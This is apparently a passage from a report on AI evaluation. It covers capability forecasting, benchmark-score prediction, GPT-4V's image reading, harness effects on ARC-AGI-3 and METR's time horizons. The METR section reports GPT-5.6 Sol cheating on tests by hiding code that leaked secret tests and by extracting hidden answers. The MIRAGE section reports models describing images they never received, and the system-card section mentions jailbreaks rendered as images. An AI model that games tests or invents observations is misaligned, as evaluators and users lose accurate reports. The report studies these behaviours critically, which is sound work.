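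In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), researchers trained the same small models repeatedly, changing only the random seed, which determines details such as the starting weights. They then tested the models on sums with longer numbers than those in training. Even when they used a smooth counterpart to exact matching, the loss on the worst token in the answer, the results fell into two clusters, with some runs having learned to add longer numbers and others not. A curve averaged over many such runs could look smooth although each run either succeeded or failed. If a developer trains a very large model only once, the result could therefore be far from even a correct forecast of the average.

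*Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) reports similar evidence from the training of small models. Several continuous measures of the model's output, including word length and vocabulary, changed abruptly at the same time, which would be an odd coincidence if scoring rules alone produced the jumps. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, also points to tasks on which performance still jumps under the alternative measures.

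An abrupt change in ability can sometimes be predicted. In the preprint *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, Howe (2026) trained 30 small models with identical settings and tried to forecast when each would become able to continue a pattern that had occurred earlier in a text. Before a model gains this ability, it forms an internal component that attends to the previous token. Ranking the 30 models by when this component formed predicted almost exactly the order in which they acquired the ability (a rank correlation of 0.977), typically 975 steps ahead, or about 15% of the training run. A rule based on training loss ranked the models equally well, but only 50 steps ahead. Howe limits the claim to small models and to abilities whose precursors are known, and nobody has identified such a precursor for more complex abilities such as legal research.

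In October 2026, *Agentic Large Language Models*, a general account of the field, still described the suddenness of these abilities as contested. All-or-nothing scoring clearly causes many of the reported jumps, probably including most of those on BIG-bench. Experiments with smooth measures make it unlikely that such scoring causes all of them, though much of that evidence comes from models far smaller than GPT-4.

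### Predicting one score from others

OpenAI's forecasts needed a series of small models trained in the same way, which only a developer has. In *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, Ruan and colleagues (2024) instead used about 100 publicly available models. They summarised each model's scores on standard benchmarks in a handful of numbers, then fitted an S-shaped curve relating those numbers to the score on another task. Different families of models fitted the same curves, because they differed mainly in how efficiently they turned compute into capability.

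With this method, Ruan and colleagues report that several supposedly emergent abilities follow a smooth curve and are predictable from small models. They also report that they could precisely predict GPT-4's performance as an agent from its scores on simpler benchmarks. Unlike OpenAI's forecast, this second kind of prediction requires a finished model that already has some scores. Testers can use it to estimate how the model will do on a test that nobody has run yet.

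The largest attempt so far is BenchPress, which two Microsoft researchers describe in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026). They collected public scores for 84 models on 133 benchmarks. Only 23.3% of the possible scores were available, since no developer reports every benchmark. Where a group of models all had scores on the same benchmarks, two numbers per model accounted for more than 90% of the variation between models.

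The first number roughly measures general capability. A higher score on any benchmark raises it, and the strongest recent models rank at the top while small or old ones rank at the bottom. The second number separates models that are relatively good at coding and long documents from those that are relatively good at web research and competition mathematics.

To fill in a missing score, BenchPress converts each percentage *s* to log(*s* / (100 − *s*)). This stretches the scale near 0 and 100, where small differences in score can reflect large differences in ability. It then adds an overall average, a term for the model's strength, a term for the benchmark's easiness, and a correction for how well that model suits that benchmark, and converts the sum back into a percentage. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested it by hiding known scores and comparing them with the predictions.

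| What BenchPress had to work from | Median error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| A random half of the model's known scores | 4.6 |
| Five benchmarks chosen to suit the data | 3.93 |
| A newly released model with one known score | 9.20 |
| A newly released model with five known scores | 4.83 |
| A newly released model with ten known scores | 2.57 |

The figure of 4.6 is the most trustworthy. Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the five benchmarks behind the 3.93 using the same data they used to measure the error, and they say the 3.93 is not an estimate for future models. The tests on new models are more realistic in one way, because BenchPress had seen only models released earlier. But the researchers counted every score they revealed as a prediction with no error. If a model has 25 known scores and they reveal ten, ten of the 25 errors are automatically zero, and the median is the third-smallest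 of the 15 actual prediction errors. The 2.57 therefore overstates the accuracy considerably, while the result with one revealed score is hardly affected.

An error of 4.6 points is small enough for many purposes. Zeng and Papailiopoulos note that repeating a test can change a score by 1 to 3 points, and that using a different evaluation harness can change it by more than 5. When two models were at least five points apart on a benchmark, BenchPress ranked them correctly 92.1% of the time. It is less useful for comparing the leading models, which are often closer than that, and half of its errors are larger than 4.6 points.

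Earlier studies had also found that models that score well on one benchmark tend to score well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite Ilić and Gignac, who found that a single factor explained 85% of the variation among 591 models on 12 benchmarks. Models can still have the "jagged" abilities described earlier in this report, because a benchmark score is an average over many questions. Two models can have nearly the same average and fail on different questions, and a weakness such as miscounting the chairs in a photograph may hardly affect any score in the table.

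Benchmarks also agree partly because bigger models do better on nearly everything. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis at Oxford, examined 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult BIG-bench tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.64 and fell to 0.48 after he accounted for model size, so size explains some of the correlation, but much of it has other causes.

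BenchPress's predictions were worse for benchmarks with few recorded scores, for benchmarks that no other benchmark resembled, and for models unlike any in the table. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept only the 20% of predictions that looked most reliable in advance, the median error fell to 1.83 points. They included only benchmarks with scores from at least eight models, so BenchPress can predict a new model's score on an established test but not on a test that no model has taken. Faults in the published scores also carry over into its predictions, and it does not forecast how a model will behave with users after release, which the later section on GPT-4o discusses.

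### New questions and new kinds of task

Kearns tested something closer to a new task by estimating each model's capabilities from 18 of the 19 tasks and using them to predict results on the one left out. His "structured capabilities model" assumes that a model's size influences its capabilities, which determine its scores with some measurement error. Its average squared error was 1.156, compared with 1.473 for the method of Ruan and colleagues and 3.561 for predictions from model size alone. The difference between the first two was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.637), so the safer conclusion is that both methods predict much better than size alone.

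These errors are not small. They are on a stretched scale like the one BenchPress uses, and on a plain version of that scale, a squared error of 1.156 is the difference between a score of 50% and one of about 75%. The squared error also varied widely between tasks, and was 0.08 for answering questions about a table of penguins but 5.88 for working out when someone could have visited a place. The errors were this large even though Kearns gave the forecasting model the results of the weaker 80% of models on the task, so it had to predict only the top 20%.

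Predicting single questions is harder than predicting averages, and it is what a user needs. Many attempts rely on item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. In its simplest form, the probability of a correct answer is

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − d)))

where *θ* is the ability of the person or model and *d* is the difficulty of the question. If the two are equal, the probability is 50%, and if ability is higher by 2, it is 88%. Newer versions replace the single ability with several, so that a question can require algebra but no geometry.

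Researchers usually grade such predictions by AUC, the probability that the method gave a higher chance of success to a question the model answered correctly than to one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, divided mathematics into 35 abilities and used a language model, with expert checks, to label which abilities each question required. They estimated the abilities of 41 models from their answers to some questions, then predicted whether the models would answer others correctly. The AUC was 0.80 to 0.89 for new questions from the same benchmark. For questions from a different mathematics benchmark, it was 0.77 to 0.86 according to the abstract, but the averages in the body of the paper range from 0.77 to 0.81. The predictions carry over quite well by either figure, but only from some mathematics questions to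 others.

Shang, Tang and He (2026), in *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, tested prediction across larger differences in subject. They used 11 sets of questions, on subjects as different as mathematics and facts from Wikipedia, and fitted a predictive model on one set and tested it on another. It predicted well within a set. Across sets, the AUC for ranking the questions that a given language model would get right fell much closer to 0.5, which is chance. They report the 90th percentile of the AUCs rather than the average, so nine in ten individual results were no better than the published figures. Predictions of which language models would do best on a given question carried over somewhat more often. A model's overall strength is therefore a much better guide to how it will do on unfamiliar kinds of questions than its earlier mistakes are. This fits the addition results described earlier,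 in which GPT-4's score in base 10 was a poor guide to its score in base 9.

*General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou et al., 2025) makes the most direct proposal for closing this gap. It uses 18 rubrics to rate what a question demands, such as logical reasoning, knowledge of natural science or keeping track of what one does not know. It rates each model's abilities on the same scales, so a model should succeed where its abilities exceed the question's demands. *Scales++* (2025) uses most of these scales to choose small samples of benchmark questions, with GPT-4o rating every question from 0 to 5 on each scale.

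A tester can rate a new question before any model has answered it, which neither BenchPress nor Kearns's model allows. Zhou and colleagues report high predictive power for single questions, including those from new tasks and benchmarks. But the scales describe what a question demands of people, and GPT-4 struggled with rare ciphers and unusual number bases because they were uncommon in its training data. A rubric for logical reasoning would rate a 13-place cipher and a 2-place cipher the same.

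Shang and colleagues caution that people may mistake predicted performance for direct evidence of reliability, and advise against using such predictions in place of tests on representative data. Most users have neither predictions nor test results, and rely on their own sense of what a model can do. The trials described later in this report test that sense.

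## GPT-4's ability to read images

OpenAI claimed at GPT-4's launch that the model could handle documents, diagrams and screenshots about as well as plain text. Most people could not check this for another six months. Researchers then found that the model could interpret some complicated pictures but got very simple ones wrong. They also found that models could answer many of the questions in image tests without the image, and this problem remained in 2026.

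### From the launch to the public release

The technical report illustrates image input with a joke from Reddit, a picture of a phone with a VGA connector, the large blue plug of an old computer monitor, in its charging port. GPT-4 described the picture panel by panel and explained that it was funny because the connector was too big and outdated for a small, modern port. In a livestream for developers, OpenAI's Greg Brockman had GPT-4 code a working website from a handwritten note. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-4 is a safer and more useful ChatGPT that understands images* (2023) called this probably the most impressive demonstration of the event.

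Like Microsoft's demonstrations, OpenAI's do not show how often the model succeeds. OpenAI also published scores on what it called a "narrow suite" of vision benchmarks. According to a copy published by the data company Labelbox, GPT-4 scored 77.2% on VQAv2, a set of questions about photographs. The best earlier general model had scored 67.6%, and the best model trained specifically for that benchmark had scored 84.3%.

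Be My Eyes, an organisation that makes tools for people who are blind or have low vision, was an early user of image input. According to OpenAI's *GPT-4V(ision) System Card* (2023), nearly 200 Be My Eyes users tried a service that described photos from their phones between March and early August 2023. By September, 16,000 people were requesting about 25,000 descriptions a day. OpenAI also gave more than a thousand other testers access over three months.

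OpenAI finished training GPT-4V, its name for the model with image input (the V stands for "vision"), in 2022, but did not publish the system card until 25 September 2023. It announced the public release the same day in *ChatGPT can now see, hear, and speak* (2023). ETCentric's *ChatGPT Goes Multimodal* (2023) reported that Plus and Enterprise subscribers would get the feature over the following two weeks.

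### What the system card covered

Most of the tests in the system card measure whether GPT-4V will answer a request, not how accurately it reads an image. OpenAI measured how often the model refused to name people in photographs, guess their jobs or respond to forbidden requests. It also turned known jailbreaks into screenshots, to see whether GPT-4V would follow instructions in an image that it would refuse as text, and replaced words with pictures, such as a knife for "kill". By release, GPT-4V refused more than 98% of requests to identify people.

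OpenAI also measured GPT-4V's accuracy at a few tasks that could be misused, such as solving the puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or working out where someone took a photo. It found that GPT-4V generally could not locate a photo more precisely than the city.

Most of the evidence on ordinary image reading came from the trial users and from outside experts whom OpenAI asked to look for weaknesses. One Be My Eyes user reported that the model had very confidently mentioned an item that was not on the menu. A blind user would find it hard to notice such an error. OpenAI reduced the number and severity of errors during the trial, but Be My Eyes still warned people not to rely on the service to read prescriptions, check for allergens or cross the street.

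The experts found further errors:

- GPT-4V sometimes merged two nearby labels in a scientific diagram into a term that does not exist.
- It missed letters and mathematical symbols, and could fail to recognise positions or match colours to a key.
- It misidentified fentanyl and cocaine from drawings of their chemical structure, though it occasionally recognised poisonous mushrooms.
- It could confuse left and right in medical scans, where the right side of the image corresponds to the patient's left.
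- It sometimes answered the same question about a scan correctly and sometimes incorrectly.

OpenAI concluded that GPT-4V was unfit for any medical function. Expert testing was qualitative, so it showed which kinds of error to expect but not how often they would occur.

### Exam scores with and without images

The exams in the technical report provide limited evidence of how well GPT-4 reads images. OpenAI reported results with and without images, but only nine of the 34 differed, and two of those were worse with images.

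| Exam | With images | Without images |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform Bar Exam | 298/400 | 298/400 |
| LSAT | 163 | 161 |
| GRE Quantitative | 163/170 | 157/170 |
| GRE Verbal | 169/170 | 165/170 |
| SAT Math | 700/800 | 690/800 |
| AMC 12 | 60/150 | 48/150 |
| AMC 10 | 30/150 | 36/150 |
| Chemistry olympiad, local section | 36/60 | 38/60 |
| AP Statistics | 5/5 | 5/5 |

Many of the exams have few images or none. The bar exam is all text, so the fact that GPT-4 scored the same on it with and without vision is not evidence about its ability to read images. In multiple-choice sections with images, OpenAI gave the version without vision a meaningless filename in place of each picture. On AP Statistics, that version often replied that it could not answer because there was no graph, but it still received the top grade.

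For the free-response questions, OpenAI replaced every picture and diagram with a written description, as objective as it could make it, and used the same answers for both versions of GPT-4. This reduced the amount of grading, but it meant that the two versions could not differ on this part of an exam. A person had also already interpreted the images for the model, since writing a description such as "the curve peaks at 40 and then falls" requires reading the graph.

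In the table's GRE and LSAT rows, the largest apparent benefit from images is on GRE Quantitative. OpenAI calculated GRE scores by multiplying the share of correct answers by 40 and adding 130, so a rise from 157 to 163 means that GPT-4 went from 67.5% to 82.5% correct. But GPT-4 also improved from 87.5% to 97.5% on GRE Verbal, a test of reading and vocabulary in which pictures should make no difference. The LSAT also tests reading and reasoning, so some of these differences must have another cause. GPT-4's answers varied from run to run, and OpenAI later discovered that it had extracted the chosen letter differently in some of the runs without images, including the GRE, though it thought the effect was minimal. Even if it was, a six-point rise on one exam is weak evidence that GPT-4 could read a graph.

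### How a picture becomes input to a language model

OpenAI has not disclosed how GPT-4 processes images, but the design of openly available models is known. *Eyes Wide Shut?* (2024), a study of visual errors in multimodal models, describes a design with three parts. An image encoder, a network trained on pictures, converts the image into lists of numbers. An adapter converts these into the form the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image and the question together and predicts an answer one token at a time.

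LLaVA, one of these open models, converts an image of 336 by 336 pixels into 576 tokens, one for each square of 14 by 14 pixels. Each token summarizes part of the image, and the encoder's training determines what the summary preserves. Most open models use an encoder called CLIP, which was trained to match pictures with their captions. A caption may well mention a dog but probably not which way it is facing, so this training does little to make CLIP record the direction.

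The encoder also usually finishes processing the image before the question is used, so it cannot process the image again to extract a detail needed for the answer. Even if the encoder preserves that detail, the language model may fail to use it.

A language model can answer questions about an image without seeing it, because it has learned what people usually write about dogs, graphs and X-rays, and multiple-choice options supply further clues. In one test, the text-only model Llama 3 had to label the five stages of a viral infection in a figure it was not given. Its response included a note that it could not see the image, but it correctly picked the option that listed the stages in their standard order.

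### Two tests of simple visual details

To find pictures that an encoder might confuse, *Eyes Wide Shut?* compared CLIP with DINOv2, an encoder trained on images without text. Each encoder represents an image as a list of numbers, or vector. The similarity of two vectors *a* and *b* is

cos(*a*, *b*) = (*a* · *b*) / (|*a*| |*b*|)

which is 1 if they point in the same direction. The researchers looked for pairs of images with a similarity above 0.95 according to CLIP but below 0.6 according to DINOv2. CLIP treated such images as nearly the same, although they differed visibly.

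The MMVP benchmark uses 150 pairs of pictures, each with a simple question about a difference between the two, such as whether a dog faces left or right. A model gets credit only if it answers correctly for both pictures, so guessing scores 25%. People got 95.7% of the questions right. GPT-4V did better than guessing, unlike most of the other models, but trailed people by more than 50 percentage points.

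The pairs were chosen for their difficulty, so the score does not show how often GPT-4V would make such mistakes with ordinary photos. The study gives better evidence of their cause in open models. Two models that used CLIP tended to fail on the same kinds of detail as CLIP itself, with correlations above 0.7. Larger CLIP models improved on only two of nine kinds, colour and the state of an object, and still had trouble with the rest, including direction and counting. Interleaving DINOv2's output with CLIP's in LLaVA raised its MMVP score from 5.5% to 16.7% without making it worse at following instructions. The encoder was therefore part of the problem, but most of the errors remained.

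In *Vision language models are blind*, Rahmanzadehgervi, Bolton and colleagues (2024) used even simpler pictures of lines, circles and squares. They generated the pictures with a program so that models could not have been trained on the same images from the web. They ran the benchmark, called BlindTest, on four commercial models, including GPT-4o but not GPT-4V.

| Task | Guessing | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet |
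|---|---|---|---|
| Count the crossings of two lines | 33.3% | 41.6% | 75.4% |
| Judge whether two circles touch or overlap | 50.0% | 75.9% | 90.8% |
| Name the circled letter in a word | 5.8% | 74.2% | 87.9% |
| Count overlapping circles | 20.0% | 41.3% | 66.5% |
| Count overlapping pentagons | 20.0% | 20.2% | 77.7% |
| Count nested squares | 25.0% | 55.8% | 92.1% |
| Count the rows and columns of a grid | 4.6% | 39.6% | 74.3% |
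| Count the coloured paths between two stations | 33.3% | 53.2% | 58.2% |
| Average | 24.0% | 50.2% | 77.8% |

The title exaggerates, since a blind model would score 24%. The researchers also assumed, without testing, that people would score 100%. That is reasonable for two circles, but some people might miscount nine overlapping pentagons. Even so, few people would expect a model that answers questions about scientific diagrams to have trouble telling whether two lines cross. GPT-4o did better than Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro on seven established vision benchmarks but worse on BlindTest, so those benchmarks could not have predicted how the two models would rank on it.

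The errors depended on spacing. Models counted separate circles well, and some approached 100% on easier versions of the tasks with the shapes or letters further apart. The two reasoning models in the study did no better than ordinary ones.

Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues also looked for the missing detail inside two small open models. They trained a linear probe, a very simple classifier, to solve two of the tasks from the encoder's output alone, and it was right at least 99.47% of the time. In these cases the encoder had kept the information, but the language model had failed to turn it into a correct answer.

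This seems to contradict *Eyes Wide Shut?*, which attributes the errors to the encoder, but the two studies tested different details. CLIP may discard the direction a dog is facing while preserving the gap between two circles. A better encoder would help with errors where the detail was discarded, but not with those where it was preserved. Neither study can show which kind of error GPT-4V made, because outsiders had no access to its encoder.

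### University-level questions and text shortcuts

Developers more often quoted scores on MMMU, a benchmark that combines vision with specialist knowledge. *MMMU* (Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) contains about 11,500 university-level problems in 30 subjects, with images such as charts, maps and chemical structures. GPT-4o scored 69.1%, close to the 76.2% scored by the weakest group of human experts.

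That score is hard to interpret as a measure of vision. Rahmanzadehgervi and colleagues cite an estimate that 42.9% of MMMU questions do not require the image. *MMMU-Pro* (Yue, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) therefore introduced a harder version. It first had four text-only models answer each question ten times and removed any question that at least three of them got right more than half the time. It then increased the number of options from four to as many as ten and discarded questions with no clear connection to their image. Finally, it added a second copy of the remaining 1,730 questions as screenshots and photos of a screen, so that the model received no separate text.

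| Version | GPT-4o | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Human experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original MMMU | 69.1% | 68.3% | 76.2–88.6% |
| Filtered, usually four options | 64.7% | 63.7% | 75.4–88.6% |
| Filtered, usually ten options | 54.0% | 55.0% | 73.0–85.4% |
| Filtered, as screenshots | 49.7% | 48.0% | 73.0–85.4% |

GPT-4o went from almost matching the weakest experts to trailing them by more than 20 points. However, the researchers did not test people on the new version. They estimated the experts' scores from the original results, assuming that a screenshot would make no difference to a person.

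The additional options caused the largest drop, partly because they made guesses less likely to be right. Suppose GPT-4o could answer a share *k* of the questions without guessing, and guessed the rest with a probability *g* of being right. Its score would be *k* + (1 − *k*)*g*. With four options *g* was about 0.249, so a score of 64.7% implies that *k* was about 53%. With ten options *g* fell to 0.128, which would lower the score to about 59% if *k* stayed the same. GPT-4o actually scored 54.0%, so roughly half of the 10.7-point drop came from fewer lucky guesses. The other half suggests that the original options had also helped GPT-4o in another way, for example by letting it rule out implausible ones.

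Even the harder version tests reasoning as well as vision. Telling GPT-4o to reason step by step raised its accuracy by 14.5 points in technology and engineering but by only 1.6 points in art and design. A low engineering score could therefore mean that a model misread a circuit diagram or that it made a mistake in the calculation.

### Right answers with wrong reasons in medicine

*Hidden flaws behind expert-level accuracy of multimodal GPT-4 vision in medicine* (Jin, Chen and colleagues, 2024) examined GPT-4V's explanations of its answers to 207 multiple-choice questions from the Image Challenge, a quiz in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. For each question, GPT-4V had to describe the image, recall relevant medical knowledge, and then reason its way to an answer. Nine physicians answered the questions in their own specialties and marked each part of GPT-4V's response.

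GPT-4V answered 81.6% of the questions correctly and the physicians 77.8%, a difference that was not statistically significant. When the physicians could look things up, they scored 95.2%. GPT-4V correctly answered 36 of the 46 questions the physicians got wrong without outside help, so it might have been useful to them as a second opinion.

But 35.5% of GPT-4V's correct answers came with a flawed explanation. The physicians found errors in 27.2% of its image descriptions for these questions, 12.4% of its reasoning and 8.9% of its recalled knowledge. In one case, it diagnosed syphilis correctly but failed to attribute two skin lesions, photographed from different angles, to the same cause. By these figures, GPT-4V gave a correct answer with a sound explanation for about 109 of the 207 questions, or 53%.

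The 53% is not directly comparable with the physicians' 77.8%, because nobody marked the physicians' explanations. In most specialties one physician marked all of GPT-4V's responses, and when others re-marked the 34 internal medicine cases, they agreed only moderately about the image descriptions. GPT-4V may also have recognised a disease from the picture and then described the picture badly, so a flawed description does not prove that it ignored the image.

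Studies that removed the images tested this more directly. In *Capability of GPT-4V(ision) in the Japanese National Medical Licensing Examination*, GPT-4V answered 76 of 98 clinical questions correctly from the text alone, and adding the images did not improve its accuracy. *Advancing medical imaging with language models*, a review, describes a similar result from Buckley and colleagues. GPT-4V included the correct diagnosis in its list for 30% of complex published cases with the images and 32% with only the text.

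Models were much less accurate when given only the image. *Diagnostic Accuracy of GPT-4 With Vision in Neuroradiology Board-Style Exam Questions* cites a study in which GPT-4V's diagnostic accuracy was 8.3% with images alone and 29.1% when the prompt supplied context. It also cites a study of six models whose accuracy ranged from 21.5% to 63.1% with images alone and from 62.5% to 76.8% with images and text. Clinicians have a patient's history as well as the scan, so it is reasonable to let models use the text, but a hospital that wants a second reading of the scan itself would learn little from the combined score.

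### Which failures have gone and which remain

The clearest improvement is in reading text. GPT-4V sometimes missed letters or merged labels, whereas GPT-4o did very well on eye charts. Most models in the MMMU-Pro study could transcribe a screenshot accurately, and telling them to do so before answering made little difference to their scores. By 2024, difficulty reading text seldom limited the leading models' performance.

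Models also improved at the simple shapes in BlindTest, though less evenly. Claude 3 Sonnet counted overlapping pentagons correctly 1.9% of the time, far worse than guessing, while its successor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, did so 77.7% of the time. A weakness can shrink that much from one version to the next, so scores from 2024 are a poor guide to what the models of 2026 can do. But leading systems still had trouble counting objects in an image at the end of 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

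It has become harder to detect when a model answers a question without seeing the image. When OpenAI withheld the graphs from the AP Statistics exam in 2023, GPT-4 often pointed out that they were missing. The models in *MIRAGE* (2026) instead described images they had not received. They often left out the clues in the question that had led them to an answer, and described a picture that would support that answer. These descriptions were not noticeably different from those the models wrote when they did have an image.

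*MIRAGE* also found that mentioning the benchmark's name made the models significantly more accurate. The paper suggests that the models had learned the benchmarks' typical patterns in training and had seen some leaked test questions. Image tests therefore suffer from contamination, as text tests do, and asking the model to explain what it saw cannot rule it out.

A tester can still run every question twice, with and without the image. *Mirage Probes* (2026) formalises the comparison. If *M* is the model, *x* the image and *q* the question, the two responses are

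*r*(image) = *M*(*x*, *q*) and *r*(no image) = *M*(∅, *q*)

where ∅ means that there is no image. If a model scores 70% with the images and 55% without them, the images account for only 15 points of its score. This works for a whole benchmark, but is less conclusive for a single answer. A model that gives the same answer both times may have ignored the picture, or it may have read the picture correctly and reached an answer that the text also suggested.

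A model's output alone cannot show whether the model used the image, so *Mirage Probes* examines its internal representations. The probes have to be trained on labels that come from comparing responses, so the labels are only a proxy for image use. Outsiders also cannot apply the method to a commercial model unless the developer gives them access to the model's internals.

Yue and colleagues removed the questions that the text-only models of 2024 could answer. A newer model that knows more may be able to answer some of the remaining questions without the image, so testers need to repeat the check with each model they test.

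## How test conditions changed the scores of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol

Withholding an image from a model changes what it has to work with, and so does changing the harness, the software that runs the test. On the day OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which designs benchmarks, published two scores for it on the same benchmark, 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with another.

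### Two harnesses for ARC-AGI-3

The benchmark, ARC-AGI-3, consists of turn-based puzzle games without instructions. A player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things, then plan how to reach the goal. People can solve all the games, and ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public to learn how many actions they needed. A model gets less credit for finishing a level if it takes far more actions than a typical person.

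ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results at six reasoning-effort settings, which control how much the model works through a problem before it acts. The results come from the "Semi-Private" games, which ARC Prize does not publish.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
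| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

The standard harness is the same for every developer's models and lets a model carry forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness uses the developer's own tools for managing context. For Astra, it keeps the hidden reasoning from one request to the next and uses compaction, which condenses the earlier part of a long conversation so that the model can continue.

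The two well-known scores come from different effort settings. At the same setting, the difference was 36 points at max effort and 45 points at high effort. Runs with the adapter cost about $17,000 to $23,000, compared with $26,000 to $50,000 without it. Astra scored 96.7% with the adapter even when reasoning effort was set to none. That run presumably had little hidden reasoning to keep, so a better record of earlier play may explain much of the improvement.

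In July, OpenAI had complained about the standard harness in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had scored only 7.8%. OpenAI found that the harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. Sol therefore had to work out the game again on each turn and gradually lost the record of its earlier moves. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and turned on compaction, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on those games.

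### Which score describes the model

OpenAI recommends testing models with the same settings as its products, because those best match real use. ARC Prize wants a minimal harness that treats all developers alike, and believes a future artificial general intelligence should be able to solve the games under those conditions. It now reports scores from both setups.

TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* objects that the 99.9% score came from an assembled system, whereas OpenAI sells a model. But it also notes that any developer can use the adapter's features, and OpenAI uses them in ChatGPT and in Codex, its coding agent. The higher score is therefore more relevant to people who use Astra with those features, and the lower one to people comparing it with other companies' models. Both scores depend partly on the harness, because even the standard one determines what the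 model can remember.

Comparing scores from different harnesses is a clearer mistake. After the launch, many people, including TNW by its own admission, compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% with that harness, which is still a very large improvement over Sol. The same mistake could exaggerate Astra's lead over its rivals. Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% with the standard harness but cleared every level with one that Nvidia built, according to TNW.

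OpenAI's launch announcement, *GPT-6 Astra*, described 99.9% as the highest score the benchmark could measure. ARC Prize agrees that Astra reached human efficiency. It needed fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels when run with the adapter at max effort. But ARC Prize does not claim that Astra is artificial general intelligence, because the games have fixed rules and definite goals and are much simpler than the real world.

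### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, introduced the 50% time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). METR timed people with relevant expertise on software and reasoning tasks, then gave the same tasks to models. Models rarely fail tasks that take people a few minutes but often fail those that take hours.

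METR then fits a curve to each model's results. In its simplest form, this is a version of the item response formula described earlier, with human time as the measure of difficulty:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ *h* − log₂ *t*)))

where *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the model's time horizon, and *β* determines how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose that *h* is two hours and *β* is 0.6. The model then succeeds at 65% of one-hour tasks and 35% of four-hour tasks, and it reaches 80% only on tasks of about 24 minutes. A model with a two-hour horizon therefore still fails many one-hour tasks. The horizon also does not measure how long the model itself works.

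The formula assumes that each doubling of the time a human needs for a task makes it harder for models by the same amount. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) checked this with results from 26 models on 228 tasks. Difficulty hardly increased between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, but elsewhere it rose roughly as the formula assumes. Going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks therefore adds much less difficulty than going from 30-minute to 5-hour tasks, although both are tenfold increases in time.

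The early part of METR's chart probably overstates the progress from GPT-4 to the reasoning model o1. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives time horizons of 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 40 minutes for o1. Most of that increase falls in the range where longer tasks are hardly any harder.

### Three time horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended mainly on how METR treated cheating. METR counts a model as cheating if it exploits a bug in the test environment or uses a method that the task forbids. In one task, Sol's interim submissions contained hidden code that revealed information about the secret tests. In another, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected cheating more often in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same harness.

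| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours | none published |

Counting a cheating attempt as a failure assumes that Sol could not have done the task honestly, and counting it as a success assumes that it could. METR does not know which is true, because an attempt that uses a shortcut does not show whether the model could have succeeded without one. Discarding the attempts avoids both assumptions but leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. The resulting interval has an upper limit of 11,400 hours, which is more than five years of full-time work.

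METR does not regard any of the three numbers as a robust measurement. Cheating obscured the capability that METR wanted to measure, and METR believes that the prompts and the exact wording of the tasks can affect how often a model cheats. METR concluded that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, but it based this on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores supplied by OpenAI. OpenAI also had to approve the report before publication, though METR says it did not change its conclusions as a result.

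### Why the estimates are weakest for the best models

Sol's time horizon would have been uncertain even if the model had never cheated. The Decoder's *GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests more than any model before it* reports that only five of METR's 228 tasks take people 16 hours or more. Solving one more of those five raises a model's success rate on them by 20 percentage points.

To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model fails as well as tasks that it solves. If the model solves nearly everything, many different curves fit the results, and some reach 50% at very long task lengths. This happened with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. METR estimated its time horizon at 12 hours, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours. Lee quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy".

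The human times are also less reliable for long tasks. Cotra (2026), who works at METR, writes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that METR has to estimate these times more often than it measures them. An error in a human time puts the task at the wrong point on the scale, even if METR records the model's success accurately.

Changing the set of tasks can change the estimates for old models too, even though the models themselves stay the same. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), a new task suite and new testing software lowered the estimated time horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. This made progress since 2023 look faster, with time horizons doubling every 131 days instead of every 165.

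METR's tasks also differ from most work. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that they are unrealistic and that the human completion times come from a small, biased sample. METR acknowledges that software can score all its tasks, which leaves less room for judgement, and that none involves working with or against other agents.

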